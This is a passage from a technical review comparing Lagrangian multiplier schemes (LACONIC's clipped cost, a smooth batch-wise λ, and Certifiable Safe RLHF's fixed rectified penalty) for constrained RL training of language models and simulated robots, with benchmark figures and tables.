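The collapse was temporary. After 350 steps, the model trained with the unclipped cost and the one trained with *LACONIC* both averaged 37.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, using 576 and 566 tokens per answer, respectively. For a coding agent, though, even a temporary collapse could use up many expensive episodes. On another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the difference lasted. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, the unclipped cost gave 47.4% accuracy and 3,281 tokens per answer, while *LACONIC* gave 48.3% and 2,119.

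Clipping changes the problem that the policy solves, because short answers can no longer offset long ones. The paper proves that this lowers the best average reward by at most B/L_max. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, that bound is 50 percentage points, so the experiments are much better evidence of the actual loss.

*LACONIC* was not very sensitive to its other settings. With a dual step of 0.01, accuracy was 48.2% with a cap of either 0.3 or 0.15. A step of 0.001 gave 47.6%. These runs measured length exactly, so they are weak evidence about sensitivity under a noisy judge.

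Clipping negative costs matters for cost models like the one in Safe RLHF, which gives safe responses scores below zero. It has no effect when an agent's cost counts violations, because a count is never negative.

### A smooth response instead of accumulation

Yu and colleagues start from the observation that, for a fixed policy, the λ between 0 and the cap that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero to the cap when cost exceeds the limit. Dual ascent with a very large step switches λ in much the same way.

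Their method calculates a new λ from each batch by solving

λ = β(ĉ + m(λ) − d)

and keeping the result between zero and the cap. Here β is a gain, unrelated to the drift penalty, and ĉ is the average cost in the batch. The term m(λ) is a weighted average of the same costs, in which each episode has weight exp((R − λC)/τ), where R and C are its reward and cost and τ is a chosen temperature. Episodes that score well count more. Since m(λ) falls as λ rises, there is only one solution, and a simple numerical search finds it.

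If every episode has the same cost c, the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d), so the penalty starts when c reaches half the limit d and grows smoothly as c rises. The method does not accumulate past violations, so it cannot suffer integral windup.

On two simulated robots with a cost limit of 25, the method spent far less training time over the limit than PPO with ordinary dual ascent:

| Robot | Updates over the limit, dual ascent | Updates over the limit, new method | Average change in λ, dual ascent | Average change in λ, new method |
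|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 38.7% | 6.7% | 0.0075 | 0.087 |
| Walker2d | 41.7% | 13.0% | 0.012 | 0.115 |

λ moved about ten times as much per update, so a steady λ is not necessary for good control of cost. An early penalty explains some of the improvement, but probably not all. Yu and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed target of half the limit. On the ant robot, it exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates and earned slightly less reward.

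Like other control methods that don't accumulate past errors, this one doesn't ensure that the final cost equals the limit, and the result depends on β. On the ant robot, the final cost was 19.7.

Small batches would be a bigger problem for a language-model agent. Suppose the limit is 5%, the right λ is 0.5, τ is 1 and violations are unrelated to reward. Then β must be about 16, not the paper's default of 0.1, to produce λ = 0.5 at the limit. With 64 episodes per batch, a typical sampling error then moves λ by about 0.5, as much as λ itself. λ varies smoothly with measured cost, but measured cost jumps from batch to batch. The paper's experiments did not include language models.

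### Keeping the penalty fixed

A more radical option is not to adapt λ at all. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d)

with a fixed λ. The penalty is rectified, meaning that it is zero when average cost is within the limit. There is no multiplier to wind up or to learn from an old batch.

Their theorem covers rewards between 0 and R_max. If λ ≥ R_max/ε, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The violation is at most ε because a policy that meets the limit has a penalized reward of at least zero, while a policy that exceeds it by more than ε has a penalized reward below R_max − λε, which is at most zero. For a coding agent with rewards of 0 or 1, using this theorem to keep the violation rate at most one percentage point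 above the limit requires a λ of at least 100.

Under the classical theory of exact penalties, a much smaller multiplier suffices. A policy that exceeds the cost limit by v can earn at most λ*·v more than the best compliant policy, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. With any fixed λ above λ*, the penalty for a violation therefore exceeds the gain, so the best policy stays within the limit. In the coding example, the bound of 7.5 from the known safe policy would be enough.

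The paper's own cost model scored 106 of the new method's 120 responses to jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. On 100 other prompts, human experts confirmed 90 responses as safe for the new method and 73 for Safe RLHF, after the same cost model had screened out the rest. Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with one trained on about 1,500 labelled examples, so the comparison does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed. The theorem also guarantees a limit only on the average cost that the cost model predicts, so a biased model still shifts the real limit.

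Cost can still oscillate when λ is fixed. In the toy loop, the penalty switches on above the cost limit of 2 and off below it. With λ = 2, cost stays within about 0.06 of the limit. With λ = 7.5, each correction is so strong that cost cycles between about 1.4 and 2.1. A smaller policy step would narrow these swings.

Small batches create a different problem, because the penalty can switch on by chance. With 64 episodes and a 5% limit, an agent with a true violation rate of 4% still exceeds the limit in about a quarter of batches. If the right average penalty weight is 0.5, a fixed λ of 7.5 reaches that average by switching on in only one batch in 15, so the agent settles at a violation rate of about 2.4%. With λ = 100, it would settle at about 1.1% and give up useful actions that the limit allows.

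The developer therefore needs a weight that is high enough to enforce the limit but not much higher, and usually does not know this value in advance. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the task. In their tests, λ = 30 put every response in the safe region but made many of them much less helpful.

*LACONIC* offers a direct comparison on DeepScaleR-1.5B with a budget of 1,000 tokens, using its own clipped cost for each response:

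| Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |

None of the three fixed values tested matched the adaptive run on both measures. A better value could lie between 0.01 and 0.05, but finding it would take more training runs. For an agent with 40-minute episodes, that search could easily take longer than tuning an adaptive multiplier.
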